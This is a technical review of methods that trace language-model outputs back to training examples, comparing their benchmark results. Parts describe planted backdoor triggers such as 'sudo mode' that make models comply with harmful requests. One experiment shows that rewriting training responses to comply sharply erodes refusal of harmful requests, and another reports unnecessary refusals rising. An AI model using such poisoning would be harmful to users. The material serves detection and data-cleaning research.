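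To predict the new distribution without retraining, they train several models on the full data and shift each one by its estimated response to the removal. On a small dataset of concrete strength, the predicted distributions were closer to the retrained ones than the original distribution was. This is a modest standard, since a method only has to do better than predicting no change.

The distributional view also gives influence functions a new justification. If the learning rate falls on a suitable schedule and SGD approaches a minimum quickly enough, SGD-influence converges to the influence function plus a component along directions in which the loss is completely flat. This result does not require the loss to be convex or have a single minimum. In the concrete experiment, the correlation between the two methods' predictions rose to about 0.9 late in training, and the flat component made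 almost no difference.

However, convergence can be slow in nearly flat directions. In the earlier one-weight example with curvature 0.01, the weight would need about 2,300 steps to cover 90% of the change the influence function predicted. We can therefore conclude little from the theorem about language models whose training stops well before a minimum.

### The effect of more accurate curvature

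Noise affects every method in a retraining test, so researchers can still compare methods on the same set of retrained models. Hong and colleagues compared five versions of the influence function this way, starting with the exact Hessian and simplifying it in four steps to K-FAC. More accurate curvature generally raised the LDS, but some simplifications lowered it much more than others.

For a network of depth eight, the table shows how much each step contributed to the total drop in LDS from the Hessian to K-FAC.

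| Simplification | After 10 epochs | After 100 epochs | After 1,000 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton matrix | 72% | 19% | 5% |
| Ignore curvature that links different layers | 13% | 26% | 47% |
| Replace each layer's matrix with EK-FAC | −2% | 30% | 9% |
| Replace EK-FAC with K-FAC | 18% | 24% | 39% |

The negative entry means the LDS rose slightly at that step. The Gauss-Newton matrix omits one term of the Hessian, the curvature of the network's outputs multiplied by the model's prediction errors. These errors shrink as the model fits the data, which explains why the first step matters much less after 1,000 epochs.

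A small error in the curvature matrix can make the scores much less accurate. After 10 epochs, the switch to the Gauss-Newton matrix accounted for 4% of the curvature error but 72% of the fall in LDS. The switch from EK-FAC to K-FAC accounted for 60% of the error and 18% of the fall. The paper's abstract attributes most of the scores' lost accuracy to K-FAC's eigenvalues, but in its tables the switch to K-FAC accounts for at most 46% of the fall in LDS.

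The early-training figures are also among the least certain, as Hong and colleagues acknowledge. They discarded directions with very small curvature, whereas the usual practice in large models is to use damping. With damping, each step's contribution might be quite different from the one reported.

### Adding scores over a group

Most practical uses of attribution involve removing many examples, so the scores need to predict the effect of removing a group. Hong and colleagues report that a 2019 study by Koh, Ang, Teo and Liang found that summed influence scores can rank the effects of removing different groups well while getting the sizes of those effects badly wrong. An engineer could use such scores to decide which of several groups to remove first, but not to predict whether removing it would fix the error.

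Redundancy makes even the ranking unreliable, because the individual effects of examples that teach the same mistake can add up to almost nothing.

Random deletion rarely tests this situation when there are many copies. If 2,000 of the summarizer's 200,000 pairs teach it to write "China" for "England", a random half of the data will almost always contain between 930 and 1,070 of them, so all the retrained models would probably make the mistake. The LDS would depend on small differences in how strongly they make it, and a method could score well without predicting what happens when all 2,000 pairs are removed.

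### STRIDE

*STRIDE* (Dagli, Harrasse et al., 2026) starts from groups of training examples and works back to individual ones. It uses the model's activations, the numbers the model computes between input and output, rather than computing gradients for each training example. It leaves the model's weights unchanged.

For each of many overlapping subsets of the training data, STRIDE learns a small correction to the model's output:

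$$\tilde o_k(x)=o(x)+B(h(x))\,a_k$$

Here *o*(*x*) are the original scores for the possible next tokens, and *h*(*x*) are the activations at one layer. All subsets share the small network *B*, and each subset *k* has its own matrix *a*ₖ. Training encourages each correction to improve predictions on its own subset, leave predictions on other examples almost unchanged, and have effects that add up across examples.

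For a new query, the program applies every correction in turn and records how much each one lowers the query's loss. It then looks for a score *w* for each training example that explains these measurements *y*:

$$\hat w=\arg\min_w\ \frac{1}{2}\lVert y-Mw\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i|w_i|$$

The matrix *M* has a 1 wherever a subset contains an example and a 0 elsewhere. The second term favours explanations in which most scores are zero.

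For example, take six training examples and four subsets, with each example in a different pair of subsets. Suppose the corrections for subsets 1 and 3 each lower the query's loss by 2, and the other two have no effect. The simplest explanation is that the one example in both subsets 1 and 3 has a score of 2 and the rest have scores of zero. Other combinations fit the measurements equally well, such as four examples with a score of 1 and one with a score of −2. The absolute scores in that combination add up to 6 instead of 2, so the formula does not select it.

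STRIDE works only if few examples matter. In theory, finding 50 influential examples among 11.4 million requires about 617 subsets, up to a constant factor, and Dagli and colleagues used 1,000 in their largest setting. If 2,000 near-identical examples shared the effect, the same formula would give about 17,300. STRIDE may therefore work poorly for errors that a model learns from many examples together.

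The paper's introduction describes the corrections as fitted to the results of actual retraining, but the training procedure uses no retrained models. It only fits each correction to the examples in its subset. The evidence that STRIDE predicts retraining therefore comes from the LDS tests, in which Dagli and colleagues used 256 subsets of the pretraining data at each of four model sizes:

| Method | 286 million parameters | 537 million | 897 million | 1.38 billion |
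|---|---|---|---|---|
| TF-IDF (word overlap) | 0.084 | 0.095 | 0.086 | 0.089 |
| GTE (general text similarity) | 0.101 | 0.113 | 0.103 | 0.128 |
| LoGRA (influence with compressed gradients) | 0.113 | 0.127 | 0.114 | 0.114 |
| AirRep (text similarity trained for attribution) | 0.141 | 0.159 | 0.144 | not feasible |
| STRIDE | 0.158 | 0.179 | 0.160 | 0.167 |

STRIDE had the highest score at every model size. On the largest model, it took 9.9 hours, compared with an estimated 52 hours for LoGRA and 116 for AirRep. All the scores are low, though noise in the retrained models may explain part of this. On the largest model, LoGRA did worse than GTE, a text-similarity model that does not use the language model under study.

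The fine-tuning results are less clear. On a model with half a billion parameters, STRIDE scored higher than AirRep on two instruction datasets, Alpaca (0.243 against 0.226) and Tulu (0.161 against 0.151). AirRep scored higher on a third instruction dataset, FLAN (0.211 against 0.193), and on SafeRLHF, a dataset about safe answers (0.461 against 0.400). However, the Alpaca test used only ten subsets and the SafeRLHF test only five. Averaging over 500 queries does not make up for the small number of subsets, because every query uses the same ones. Tulu and FLAN had 100 subsets each, and each method scored higher on one of them.

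These tests also give mixed evidence on whether better curvature estimates improve attribution. TracIn, which ignores curvature, scored higher than LoGRA on Alpaca, Tulu and FLAN, but much lower on SafeRLHF. The methods differ in other ways, including LoGRA's compression, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of curvature. Still, it gives some support to Sindlinger and colleagues' suggestion that plain gradient similarity may be a better choice than it seems.

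Dagli and colleagues also used the scores to choose training data. For each of 66 tasks, they selected 1,000 of 100,000 examples, fine-tuned a fresh model on them, and measured the word overlap between its answers and the correct ones. The average overlap score was 43.0 with random selection, 49.7 with STRIDE, 49.9 with LoGRA and 49.5 with TF-IDF. Because TF-IDF achieved nearly all of the benefit just by counting shared words, success at data selection is weak evidence that a method has found the examples that caused a model's output.

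### Deleting, upweighting and rewriting

An engineer who wants to change a model's behaviour cares most about the examples at the top and bottom of the ranking. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* tests these directly. Its main experiment studies abstention, or declining to answer a question that has no reliable answer, such as "How long will it be before artificial intelligence takes over the world?"

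The researchers fine-tuned four language models with between 1 and 7 billion parameters on the same 64,000 instructions and responses. Using EK-FAC, they scored every example for its effect on the log-probability of abstaining answers to 300 questions. They then took the 1,600 strongest proponents of abstention and the 1,600 strongest opponents, and changed one group at a time in three ways:

- They deleted the examples.
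- They doubled the examples' weight in the training loss.
- They kept the instructions but replaced the responses, either with statements declining to answer or with statements agreeing to help.

After each change, the researchers fine-tuned the original model again with the data in the same order, and compared the result with that of making the same change to randomly chosen examples.

Deleting opponents or doubling the weight of proponents did not reliably make the model abstain more often, as it would have if the scores predicted the effects of retraining. The effects were unstable throughout training, were often no larger than with random examples, and sometimes went in the wrong direction. Changing the weight further or varying the number of selected examples from 800 to 3,200 did not produce a consistent pattern.

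Rewriting had much larger effects. The table shows how often each model abstained on unanswerable questions after the researchers replaced responses with statements declining to answer.

| Model | No change | Random examples rewritten | Proponents rewritten | Opponents rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 35% | 39% | 43% | 49% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 48% | 48% | 56% | 63% |
| Gemma3-4B | 42% | 47% | 63% | 49% |
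| OLMo2-7B | 47% | 50% | 60% | 63% |

Rewriting the proponents often caused a large early increase that faded, while the effect of rewriting the opponents tended to grow later in training, possibly because many proponents already contain an abstaining response, so rewriting them changes little. Rewriting an opponent removes a response that teaches the model to answer and adds one that teaches it to abstain. Gemma3-4B did not follow this pattern.

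Some of the models' gain came with unnecessary refusals. The share of OLMo2-7B's abstentions that were correct fell from 77% to 68% with rewritten opponents.

A second experiment, on refusing harmful requests, includes results for all the changes. The table gives OLMo2-7B's safety score on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. Higher scores are safer, and the model scored 0.841 when trained on the unchanged data.

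| Change | Proponents of refusal | Opponents of refusal | Random examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double the weight | 0.816 | 0.863 | 0.853 |
| Delete | 0.825 | 0.825 | 0.806 |
| Rewrite to refuse | 0.859 | 0.838 | 0.844 |
| Rewrite to comply | 0.416 | 0.584 | 0.631 |

Doubling the weight of proponents made the model slightly less safe, and doubling the weight of opponents made it slightly safer, the opposite of what the influence scores implied. Rewriting responses to comply had a large effect even when the examples were chosen at random. On another test of harmful requests, rewriting random examples lowered the model's score from 0.792 to 0.346, and rewriting proponents lowered it to 0.334, so selecting examples by influence added very little there.

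These results are evidence against using influence scores to decide what to delete or upweight, at least at this scale. The scores could still be meaningful, because the formula estimates the effect of a tiny change in an example's weight, and thousands of remaining examples may teach the same behaviour as the deleted ones. The success of rewriting does not confirm the formula, because the original score did not include the new response's gradient.

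Rewriting does show that the scores can find examples that are useful for teaching the model new behavior. To test whether the scores simply find instructions on the right topic, the researchers selected the examples whose activations most strongly indicated an unanswerable question. Rewriting those responses to abstain worked much less well, probably because many of them already abstained. Influence scores also beat TRAK, plain gradient products and several other ways of choosing examples. However, the comparison did not include BM25 or any other text search, so it is unclear how much of the advantage requires gradients.

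Selecting examples by the smallest model's rankings also usually beat random selection for the other three models. OLMo2-1B and OLMo2-7B shared 42% of their top 1,600 examples and 50% of their bottom 1,600. The scores therefore seem to reflect properties of the examples that matter to several models, as well as facts about one model's training.

### How far attribution methods agree

When retraining takes too much compute, a researcher can compare two attribution methods with each other. If they rank the same examples very differently, they cannot both predict the results of retraining well. Agreement doesn't prove that either is right, since both may make the same mistake.

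*On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 methods on seven language models, each fine-tuned on five tasks. The methods used gradients, the model's internal states, separate text-embedding models or word overlap. The comparison covered 1,000 random training documents for each combination of model and task.

Rankings from different families of methods correlated weakly, and the correlation between gradient and embedding methods was negligible. Only the two embedding models agreed well on full rankings. Even among gradient methods, rankings corrected for curvature had almost no correlation, on average, with uncorrected ones. This pattern held across model families and sizes. The low correlations may partly reflect the choice of documents, because most of 1,000 random documents probably have little influence on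 a given query, so their order could be mostly noise.

Schoenegger and Roth also fitted a classifier for each query to test whether one method's scores could predict which of two documents another method would rank higher. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only between methods of the same family, but the curvature-corrected scores and the plain gradient scores predicted each other well even though their rank correlation was negligible. They conclude that methods can agree on pairs of documents while disagreeing on the full ranking, and that this may explain why different methods often do equally well in practice.

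For a single query, that explanation doesn't work. Kendall's tau is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. If the classifier simply kept the order, its accuracy would be (1 + τ)/2. But it can also learn to reverse the order, so its accuracy is about

$$\frac{1+|\tau|}{2}$$

High accuracy therefore requires a tau far from zero, whether positive or negative. If two methods have a tau of 0.6 for one query and −0.6 for another, their average correlation is zero, yet the classifiers are right about 80% of the time on both. The likely explanation is that the methods agree on some queries and rank the documents in nearly the opposite order on others. In that case, a researcher could not safely substitute one method for the other without knowing which queries reverse the order.

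## Tests with planted errors

When two methods rank the same documents in opposite orders, researchers need a test with a known answer to tell which one is right. They can create one by corrupting some training examples in a specific way, training a model on the data, and checking that it makes the matching mistake. They then use the mistake as a query and see how highly each method ranks the corrupted examples. This takes one training run instead of hundreds, so it is practical for models with billions of parameters.

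Researchers know that the corrupted examples together caused the mistake, but not how much each one contributed. A method therefore scores well by finding every example with the fault, even those that hardly affected the model. Planted faults are also more uniform than most natural ones. In every England-China swap, the article mentions England and the summary replaces it with "China", so someone who knew this pattern could find most of the swaps with a text search.

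### Swapped names in news summaries

Ladhak and colleagues planted four name swaps in XSum, a collection of news articles with one-sentence summaries. When an article and its summary both contained the original name, they replaced it in the summary with probability one half. About half of the summaries for each name therefore stayed correct, so a method that only found articles about England, one of the replaced names, would be wrong about half the time. They trained BART-base, a small pretrained text model, for ten epochs and used five faulty summaries per swap as queries.

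The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve, in percent. BartScore is a baseline that compares texts using a model's internal representations.

| Swap | Faulty pairs | Share of data | Random | BM25 | BartScore | TracIn | CEA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| England to China | 2,383 | 1.17% | 1.15 | 31.65 | 8.96 | 5.70 | 94.14 |
| Wales to Scotland | 1,881 | 0.92% | 0.92 | 7.70 | 1.25 | 2.66 | 90.32 |
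| Australia to France | 722 | 0.35% | 0.39 | 9.60 | 2.07 | 2.44 | 91.73 |
| London to Belfast | 1,234 | 0.60% | 0.60 | 2.70 | 3.39 | 2.05 | 96.40 |
| Mean | | | 0.77 | 12.91 | 3.91 | 3.21 | 93.15 |

Contrastive Error Attribution (CEA) found nearly all the swaps, while TracIn did little better than a random ordering and worse on average than counting shared words.

To find out which parts of CEA were responsible, Ladhak and colleagues tested reduced versions of it on the London-Belfast swap and added CEA's contrast and classifier to TracIn.

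| Method | Area under the precision-recall curve |
|---|---|
| CEA | 96.40 |
| CEA without the classifier | 86.47 |
| CEA without the contrast | 17.72 |
| TracIn | 2.05 |
| TracIn with the contrast and the classifier | 86.83 |

Most of the gain comes from the contrast. Removing it lowers the score by 79 points, to 17.72, although the paper is unclear about whether the classifier was also removed in that test. If it was, the contrast accounts for 69 of those points and the classifier for 10. Using loss differences instead of gradient products adds about 10 points, the gap between full CEA and the improved TracIn.

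The classifier could hardly have helped TracIn without the contrast. It learns from the 500 top-ranked examples, and with an area of 2.05, most of TracIn's top 500 must have been clean. But once the contrast has produced a good ranking, the classifier can help a lot. On the Wales-Scotland swap, it raised CEA's score from 68.55 to 90.32. Without the classifier, using ten queries instead of five raised the score to 72.31, and further queries did not improve it.

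Another of their checks raises doubts about what CEA detects. They ran it without the classifier from different checkpoints of the England-China model, and it scored 82.47 at checkpoint 0, 85.70 at checkpoint 1 and 76.92 at checkpoint 10. Since the run lasted ten epochs and its checkpoints are numbered 0 to 10, checkpoint 0 is presumably the model before fine-tuning, which had not seen any of the swapped summaries. If so, CEA found most of the faulty examples with a model that they had not influenced. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that CEA can find examples that share a given fault, but weaker evidence that it can tell which examples caused an output.

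### From planted errors to natural ones

Finding examples that share a fault is enough for cleaning data, and Ladhak and colleagues tested this on two datasets with natural errors. On the first, a *New York Times* collection, their model, BART-large, often wrote summaries that named people the article never mentioned. They corrected 20 such summaries by hand, used them as queries, removed the highest-ranked training examples and retrained the model. They counted the remaining errors with a program that recognizes names. ROUGE-L measures how closely a summary's wording matches the human-written one.

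| Method | Examples removed | Summaries with an unsupported name | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 18.05% | 44.54 |
| Oracle | 23,000 | 7.14% | 44.94 |
| BM25 | 20,000 | 16.04% | 44.22 |
| BM25 | 50,000 | 14.81% | 43.67 |
| BartScore | 20,000 | 15.00% | 44.28 |
| BartScore | 50,000 | 14.27% | 43.11 |
| TracIn | 20,000 | 17.16% | 43.16 |
| TracIn | 50,000 | 17.86% | 41.16 |
| CEA | 20,000 | 11.90% | 43.82 |
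| CEA | 50,000 | 5.24% | 42.51 |

Removing 50,000 examples with CEA reduced the error rate by about 70%. Removing the same number with TracIn left the rate almost unchanged, so removing that much data does not lower it by itself.

The oracle used the name-recognition program to remove every training example whose summary contained an unsupported name. CEA reached a lower error rate than the oracle only after removing about twice as many examples, and it lost 2.03 points of ROUGE-L while the oracle gained 0.40. When both removed a similar number of examples, the oracle did much better. CEA's loss in ROUGE-L therefore probably comes from useful examples it removed along with the faulty ones.

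CEA's ranking was also much less accurate than on the planted swaps. Judged by the same name-recognition program, it had an area under the precision-recall curve of 44.72, compared with 17.75 for a random ordering and about 21 or 22 for the other methods. The score may understate CEA's accuracy, because the program missed some names, including the *Times* critics Joanne Starkey and Jon Pareles.

Those two names show that even this natural error follows a pattern. *Times* summaries often begin with the name of the reviewer or columnist, which the article text leaves out, so the model learned to add a name that it could not get from the text. The original model credited a theatre review by Peter Marks to Ben Brantley. When retrained without the examples CEA removed, the model named no reviewer.

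The second dataset, E2E, pairs structured facts about restaurants with written descriptions, many of which omit a fact or add a false one. Using five corrected descriptions as queries, CEA reduced the semantic error rate from 6.08 to 2.76, while TracIn reduced it to 5.08. An oracle, which followed rules that other researchers had written after studying hundreds of examples by hand, reduced it to 1.43. All three methods removed the same number of examples. Text quality, measured by ROUGE-L, rose slightly here, from 53.42 to 54.19 with CEA and to 54.44 with the oracle.

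On E2E, CEA ranked faulty examples modestly better than TracIn, with an area of 71.60 compared with 65.79 for TracIn and 50.49 for a random ordering. Yet removing the examples CEA selected prevented more than three times as many errors as removing those TracIn selected. The number of faulty examples a method finds therefore does not fully predict the effect of removing them and retraining.

Ladhak and colleagues assume that a model's errors come from noise in its training data, and both experiments fit that assumption. Earlier research had already documented the noise in these kinds of data, and both oracles succeeded, which confirms that removing it helps.

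### The same swaps in larger models

Wu and colleagues repeated the four swaps with three 7-billion-parameter models to test Debias and Denoise Attribution (DDA). They planted about 1,000 examples of each swap among 204,054 training pairs. The table gives the area under the ROC curve in percent, averaged over the four swaps. A random ordering would score 50.

| Method | LLaMA2-7B | Qwen2-7B | Mistral-7B |
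|---|---|---|---|
| TRAK | 58.0 | 61.4 | 63.8 |
| TracIn, normalized | 57.4 | 58.4 | 56.6 |
| CEA | 58.9 | 62.8 | 69.3 |
| BM25 | 74.4 | 74.4 | 74.4 |
| DDA | 91.6 | 89.9 | 87.2 |

For England-China on LLaMA2, 71.0% of DDA's top 500 examples were faulty, compared with 50.8% for BM25 and 21.6% for CEA.

CEA's result is hard to reconcile with the original paper, where it averaged 99.0 on the same measure and the same swaps. The change in data explains little of the difference, because BM25, which uses no model, fell only from 81.7 to 74.4. Either CEA works much worse on large language models, or the replication differed in some important way. Wu and colleagues do not report the step size or number of steps they used for CEA, or whether they included its classifier. Their experiment is good evidence that DDA can find planted swaps in large models, but it does not show that DDA is better than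 a well-tuned CEA.

They also did not test DDA without its contrast, so its contribution is unknown. They removed the other two parts in turn, using LLaMA2 and the England-China swap:

| Version | Faulty examples in the top 500 | Area under the ROC curve |
|---|---|---|
| Full DDA | 71.0% | 93.49 |
| Without averaging over checkpoints | 45.8% | 84.78 |
| Without subtracting the base model's score | 15.8% | 67.88 |

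DDA without the base model's score is similar to TracIn with a contrast. In Ladhak and colleagues' ablation, TracIn with a contrast and a classifier had an ROC area of 99.68. The gap may exist because DDA's contrast uses summaries of different articles instead of corrected versions of the same summaries. The missing classifier and the different model could also explain it.

### Gradients against internal representations

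Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, reached a more negative conclusion about influence functions. They compared three gradient methods (a plain gradient product, LiSSA and DataInf) with RepSim, which uses no gradients and scores two texts by the cosine similarity of the model's internal activations. DataInf approximates the inverse Hessian by averaging the inverses of many simple matrices instead of inverting their average.

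They fine-tuned Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B with LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed, and set three kinds of task. In the first, they mixed 20 harmful answers with benign ones. The second had no planted error, and any training example from the query's class counted as correct. In the third, they planted backdoors, which are phrases such as "sudo mode" that make the model comply with harmful requests. The table shows how often the top-ranked training example was correct for Llama2-7B.

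| Task | Gradient product | LiSSA | DataInf | RepSim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers, 50% of the data | 95.0% | 95.0% | 92.5% | 97.5% |
| Harmful answers, 25% | 29.2% | 40.8% | 52.5% | 97.5% |
| Harmful answers, 8% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 7.3% | 97.7% |
| Emotions, 5 classes | 26.7% | 27.2% | 33.2% | 88.5% |
| Sentence transformations, 10 classes | 14.0% | 15.0% | 39.0% | 100% |
| Arithmetic, 10 classes | 98.0% | 98.0% | 99.0% | 100% |
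| Backdoor, 1 trigger | 72.0% | 72.0% | 73.0% | 100% |
| Backdoor, 3 triggers | 32.7% | 37.0% | 52.0% | 100% |
| Backdoor, 5 triggers | 42.6% | 42.6% | 26.0% | 100% |

With 8% harmful data, the gradient product picked a harmful example for only 0.1% of queries, while random choice would have done so for 8%. This suggests that a few benign examples with large gradients ranked first for nearly every query. For a question about insider trading, two of the methods ranked an explanation of linear regression first. Normalized scores address this problem, but none of the three gradient methods used them.

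RepSim did less well when it had to find all the harmful examples. With 8% harmful data, its top 20 contained only 51.3% of them for Llama2 and 16.1% for Mistral. The class tasks also favour similarity, because they count examples of the same class as correct even though these need not be the most influential. To check this, Li and colleagues fine-tuned new models on the examples each method ranked highest. RepSim's selections gave better models on the emotion and sentence tasks and similar ones on arithmetic. This shows that the selections were useful for training, but not that they caused the original outputs.

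Li and colleagues suggest three causes for the failures:

- The inverse Hessian is inaccurate. They argue that a LoRA model's Hessian has few curved directions, so its damped inverse is close to a multiple of the identity.
- Fine-tuning has no clear point of convergence. The gradient scores' accuracy was poor and unstable from checkpoint to checkpoint, while RepSim's was steady.
- Influence functions measure changes in parameters, which may not reflect changes in behaviour.

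The argument about the Hessian holds along the many flat directions, but training gradients tend to lie along the few curved ones, where it holds only if the damping is heavy. Still, LiSSA and the plain gradient product had nearly identical scores, so the curvature correction made little difference in these runs. More accurate approximations such as EK-FAC might have done better, but Li and colleagues did not test them.

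Their evidence for the third cause is weak. Fine-tuning on harmful data and fine-tuning on benign data both moved the parameters by a distance of 0.13, but the harmful data raised the success rate of harmful requests by 90.71 percentage points, while the benign data changed it by only 0.24 points. This shows that distance is a poor measure of behaviour, but the influence function does not assume that distance is a good measure. An influence score also depends on the query's gradient, so two parameter changes of equal length can have very different scores.

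### Similar but harmless examples

In most of these tests, the clean data are easy to tell apart from the planted data. In *DATE-LM*, a benchmark for attribution methods, Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) hid fewer than 100 unsafe conversations among 10,000 ordinary ones. To make the two harder to tell apart, they created a second version with 66 to 121 added conversations in which a user makes a similar unsafe request and the model refuses, which are the examples a developer would most want to keep.

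The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve in percent, averaged over three sets of unsafe data. LESS compares gradients by cosine similarity after compressing them and rescaling them as the Adam optimizer does. WildGuard is a model trained to recognize unsafe text, so its results do not depend on the model under study.

| Method | Llama3.2-1B | With refusals added | Llama3.1-8B | With refusals added |
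|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient product | 55.0 | 30.2 | 37.1 | 23.4 |
| Gradient cosine | 68.6 | 51.0 | 56.7 | 44.2 |
| LESS | 69.5 | 48.1 | 62.7 | 37.2 |
| EK-FAC | 60.9 | 33.4 | not feasible | not feasible |
| Representation similarity | 75.9 | 59.7 | 98.9 | 58.5 |
| WildGuard | 82.7 | 81.7 | 82.7 | 81.7 |

Representation similarity was almost perfect on the larger model, but it lost 40 points when Jiao and colleagues added the refusals. Its results had apparently depended more on the subject of the conversations than on whether the answers were harmful. The gradient methods also lost accuracy, while WildGuard was almost unaffected.

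All these results use unsafe answers from the benchmark's own data as queries. When Jiao and colleagues instead used unsafe answers that a 1-billion-parameter model had written, detection mostly failed. On the three sets of unsafe data, LESS's scores fell from 38.8, 72.4 and 100 to 9.7, 0.6 and 0.2, where a random ordering would score about 1 or less. They attribute the drop to noise in the gradients of the model's own answers. This is a serious problem because attribution is usually meant to find where a model's own output came from. A high score with the benchmark's answers shows that a method can match unsafe examples to others from the same source.

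### False facts and shared words

DATE-LM also shows how much BM25's result depends on the test. In FTRACE, an existing benchmark, the correct training examples state the same fact as the query and share many of its words. Jiao and colleagues instead planted false facts by consistently replacing one answer with another, such as "Italy" with "Canada". One altered training example says that an Italian cheese was created in Canada, and the query is the model's claim that an Italian businessman died in Canada. The two texts have little in common except the false answer.

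The table shows the share of correct training examples that each method ranked in its top 50, for Llama3.2-1B.

| Method | True facts (FTRACE) | Planted false facts |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 85.8% | 23.6% |
| Representation similarity | 45.0% | 55.2% |
| Gradient product | 4.9% | 46.5% |
| Gradient cosine | 12.9% | 58.4% |
| LESS | 16.5% | 57.3% |
| EK-FAC | 8.7% | 48.5% |

BM25 was by far the best method on one test and the worst on the other. Jiao and colleagues consider the version with planted errors fairer. It is fairer for testing how well a method finds influential examples, but not for testing how well it finds passages that support a claim.

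The researchers then removed each method's top ten examples for each planted replacement and retrained the models. For the 8-billion-parameter model, gradient cosine had found 62.6% of the planted examples and representation similarity 62.5%. But the retrained model repeated the false facts for 1.0% of queries after removing gradient cosine's examples, 20.2% after removing representation similarity's, and 27.3% after removing BM25's. Gradients may therefore have identified the planted examples that had the most effect on the model's answers. The size of the effect is uncertain because the paper has no comparison with removing random examples. It also tested only queries for which the original model had always given the false answer, so retraining alone could have changed some of those answers.

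The methods also ranked differently on unsafe data when judged by retraining. For all three models and all three sets of unsafe data, removing 30 examples chosen by LESS gave a lower success rate for harmful requests than removing 30 chosen by representation similarity, WildGuard or a gradient-based safety detector. This included the 8-billion-parameter model, although representation similarity was much better at finding unsafe examples there. But some differences were small, and in one case the success rate rose from 38.7% to 42.0% after the removals by LESS, so results probably vary considerably between training runs.

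Gradients had less of an advantage in the benchmark's data-selection tests. After continued pretraining on selected text, a 1-billion-parameter model had an average accuracy of 47.56% with gradient cosine, 47.49% with BM25 and 46.73% with random text. A classifier that rates text by educational value reached 47.73% and used about a tenth of the compute that gradient cosine did.

### Representation gradient tracing

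The authors who found that RepSim beat influence functions later combined representations with gradients. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, describe representation gradient tracing, or RepT. It computes how the loss would change if the model's internal activations changed, instead of its weights. For each example, RepT joins two vectors from one layer:

$$h(z)=\big[\,H_{\text{last prompt token}}\,,\;\nabla_{H}L_{\text{first response token}}\,\big]$$

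Here *H* denotes the activations. The first vector summarizes the prompt, and the second shows how the activations would have to change to make the response more likely. The score is the cosine similarity between the *h* of a training example and the *h* of the query. Both vectors are short, so RepT needs only 14 kilobytes per example for Llama2-7B. On one test, RepT took 0.37 hours and an influence function took 20.11 hours.

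The tests used 250 harmful answers planted among 4,750 ordinary ones, a backdoor planted in 250 of 5,000 examples, and 100 false statements planted among 900 ordinary instructions. The false statements confused silver with sodium or Canada with Korea. The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve in percent for Llama2-7B.

| Method | Harmful answers | Backdoor | Silver as sodium | Canada as Korea |
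|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence function | 8.6 | 6.0 | 51.8 | 41.4 |
| TracIn | 11.7 | 6.2 | 55.0 | 54.2 |
| LESS | 59.1 | 8.7 | 25.0 | 39.1 |
| LoGra | 19.1 | 4.2 | 58.8 | 40.9 |
| RepT | 100.0 | 100.0 | 98.8 | 96.2 |

Results for Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3-8B were similar, with RepT never below 93.

These scores are impressive, but the tests lack the features that made the others difficult. The 100 false statements about silver are mixed with 900 instructions on general subjects, with no set of true statements about silver for comparison, so a method could find most of them by topic. The backdoor always begins with the letters "TY", which a text search would find. The paper compares RepT only with gradient methods, not with BM25. It does test the activations and their gradients separately, and both did worse than the combination, so RepT improves somewhat on plain similarity. RepT has not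 been tested on separating harmful answers from refusals, as DATE-LM requires.

### Why the results differ

Results probably depend most on whether the clean data include examples on the same subject as the errors. Without such examples, a method can find the errors by matching subjects, which representation similarity does very well. Otherwise, it has to distinguish faulty examples from correct ones on the same subject. In XSum, half of the England summaries were correct, and CEA could separate them from the faulty ones because its corrected outputs specified the difference. *DATE-LM*'s refusals posed a similar problem, but the methods had no corrected outputs to use. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) examines such effects by changing one property of the training data at a time. In its fact-tracing tests, both distracting and redundant examples lowered performance.

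BM25, a word-search baseline, is strong when the query shares words with the planted examples, so a method that beats it on false facts may lose to it on true ones. A paper that compares only gradient methods can report a large improvement on a task that word search would solve.

Many of the weakest gradient results come from methods that don't correct for gradient length. The loss normally averages over the tokens in a response, and the gradients of different tokens partly cancel. If the token gradients were independent, the gradient of a 4-token answer would be about five times as long as that of a 100-token answer, and short answers would rank highly for almost any query. The RepT experiments confirmed that shorter responses had longer gradients, and in *DATE-LM*'s planted tests, cosine similarity beat the plain dot product for every model. A poor result for unnormalized scores is therefore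 weak evidence against gradient methods in general.

Even a perfect ranking of planted examples doesn't fully show how removing some of them would change the model. Suppose 250 examples teach the same error and any 50 would be enough to cause it. A method that ranks all 250 first gets a perfect score, but removing its top 100 would leave 150, and the model would still make the error.

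## Tests that filter a known property out of the corpus

Instead of planting errors, researchers can take an ordinary corpus and remove every sentence that has a certain property, such as a reflexive pronoun. The test has three steps:

1. Find the sentences that have the property and separate them from the rest of the corpus.
2. Train a full model on everything and a filtered model on the rest. If only the full model gets a query right, it presumably needed the sentences that the filtered model never saw.
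3. Score the full model's training data for that query and check whether the sentences with the property rank at the top.

Step 2 is necessary because models can learn a construction from sentences that don't contain it.

### Direct and indirect evidence

A sentence is direct evidence for a construction if it contains the construction, and indirect evidence if a learner has to infer the construction from it. *Can Language Models Induce Grammatical Knowledge from Indirect Evidence?* (Oba, Oseki and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with an invented noun, "wug". A model could learn that "wug loves himself" is acceptable and "wug loves herself" is not by reading the acceptable sentence, which is direct evidence. It could also learn this from indirect evidence, such as "wug is helping himself", which has the same structure but different words, or "wug helped his friend", which has a different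 structure but still shows that "wug" is masculine.

Patil, Jumelet and colleagues (2024), in *Filtered Corpus Training (FiCT) Shows that Language Models Can Generalize*, removed the direct evidence for 15 grammatical phenomena, one at a time, and trained small models on the remaining text. In one case they removed every sentence whose subject contains a prepositional phrase, then tested whether the model still preferred "A sketch of lights doesn't appear" to "A sketch of lights don't appear". For transformers, accuracy on the affected minimal pairs fell by only 4.6 percentage points on average, though the drop varied widely and was 29 points for words like "ever" after "only". Accuracy doesn't capture the full loss, because filtering usually shrank the gap in log-probability between the two sentences, but a model that started with a wide gap still preferred the correct one.

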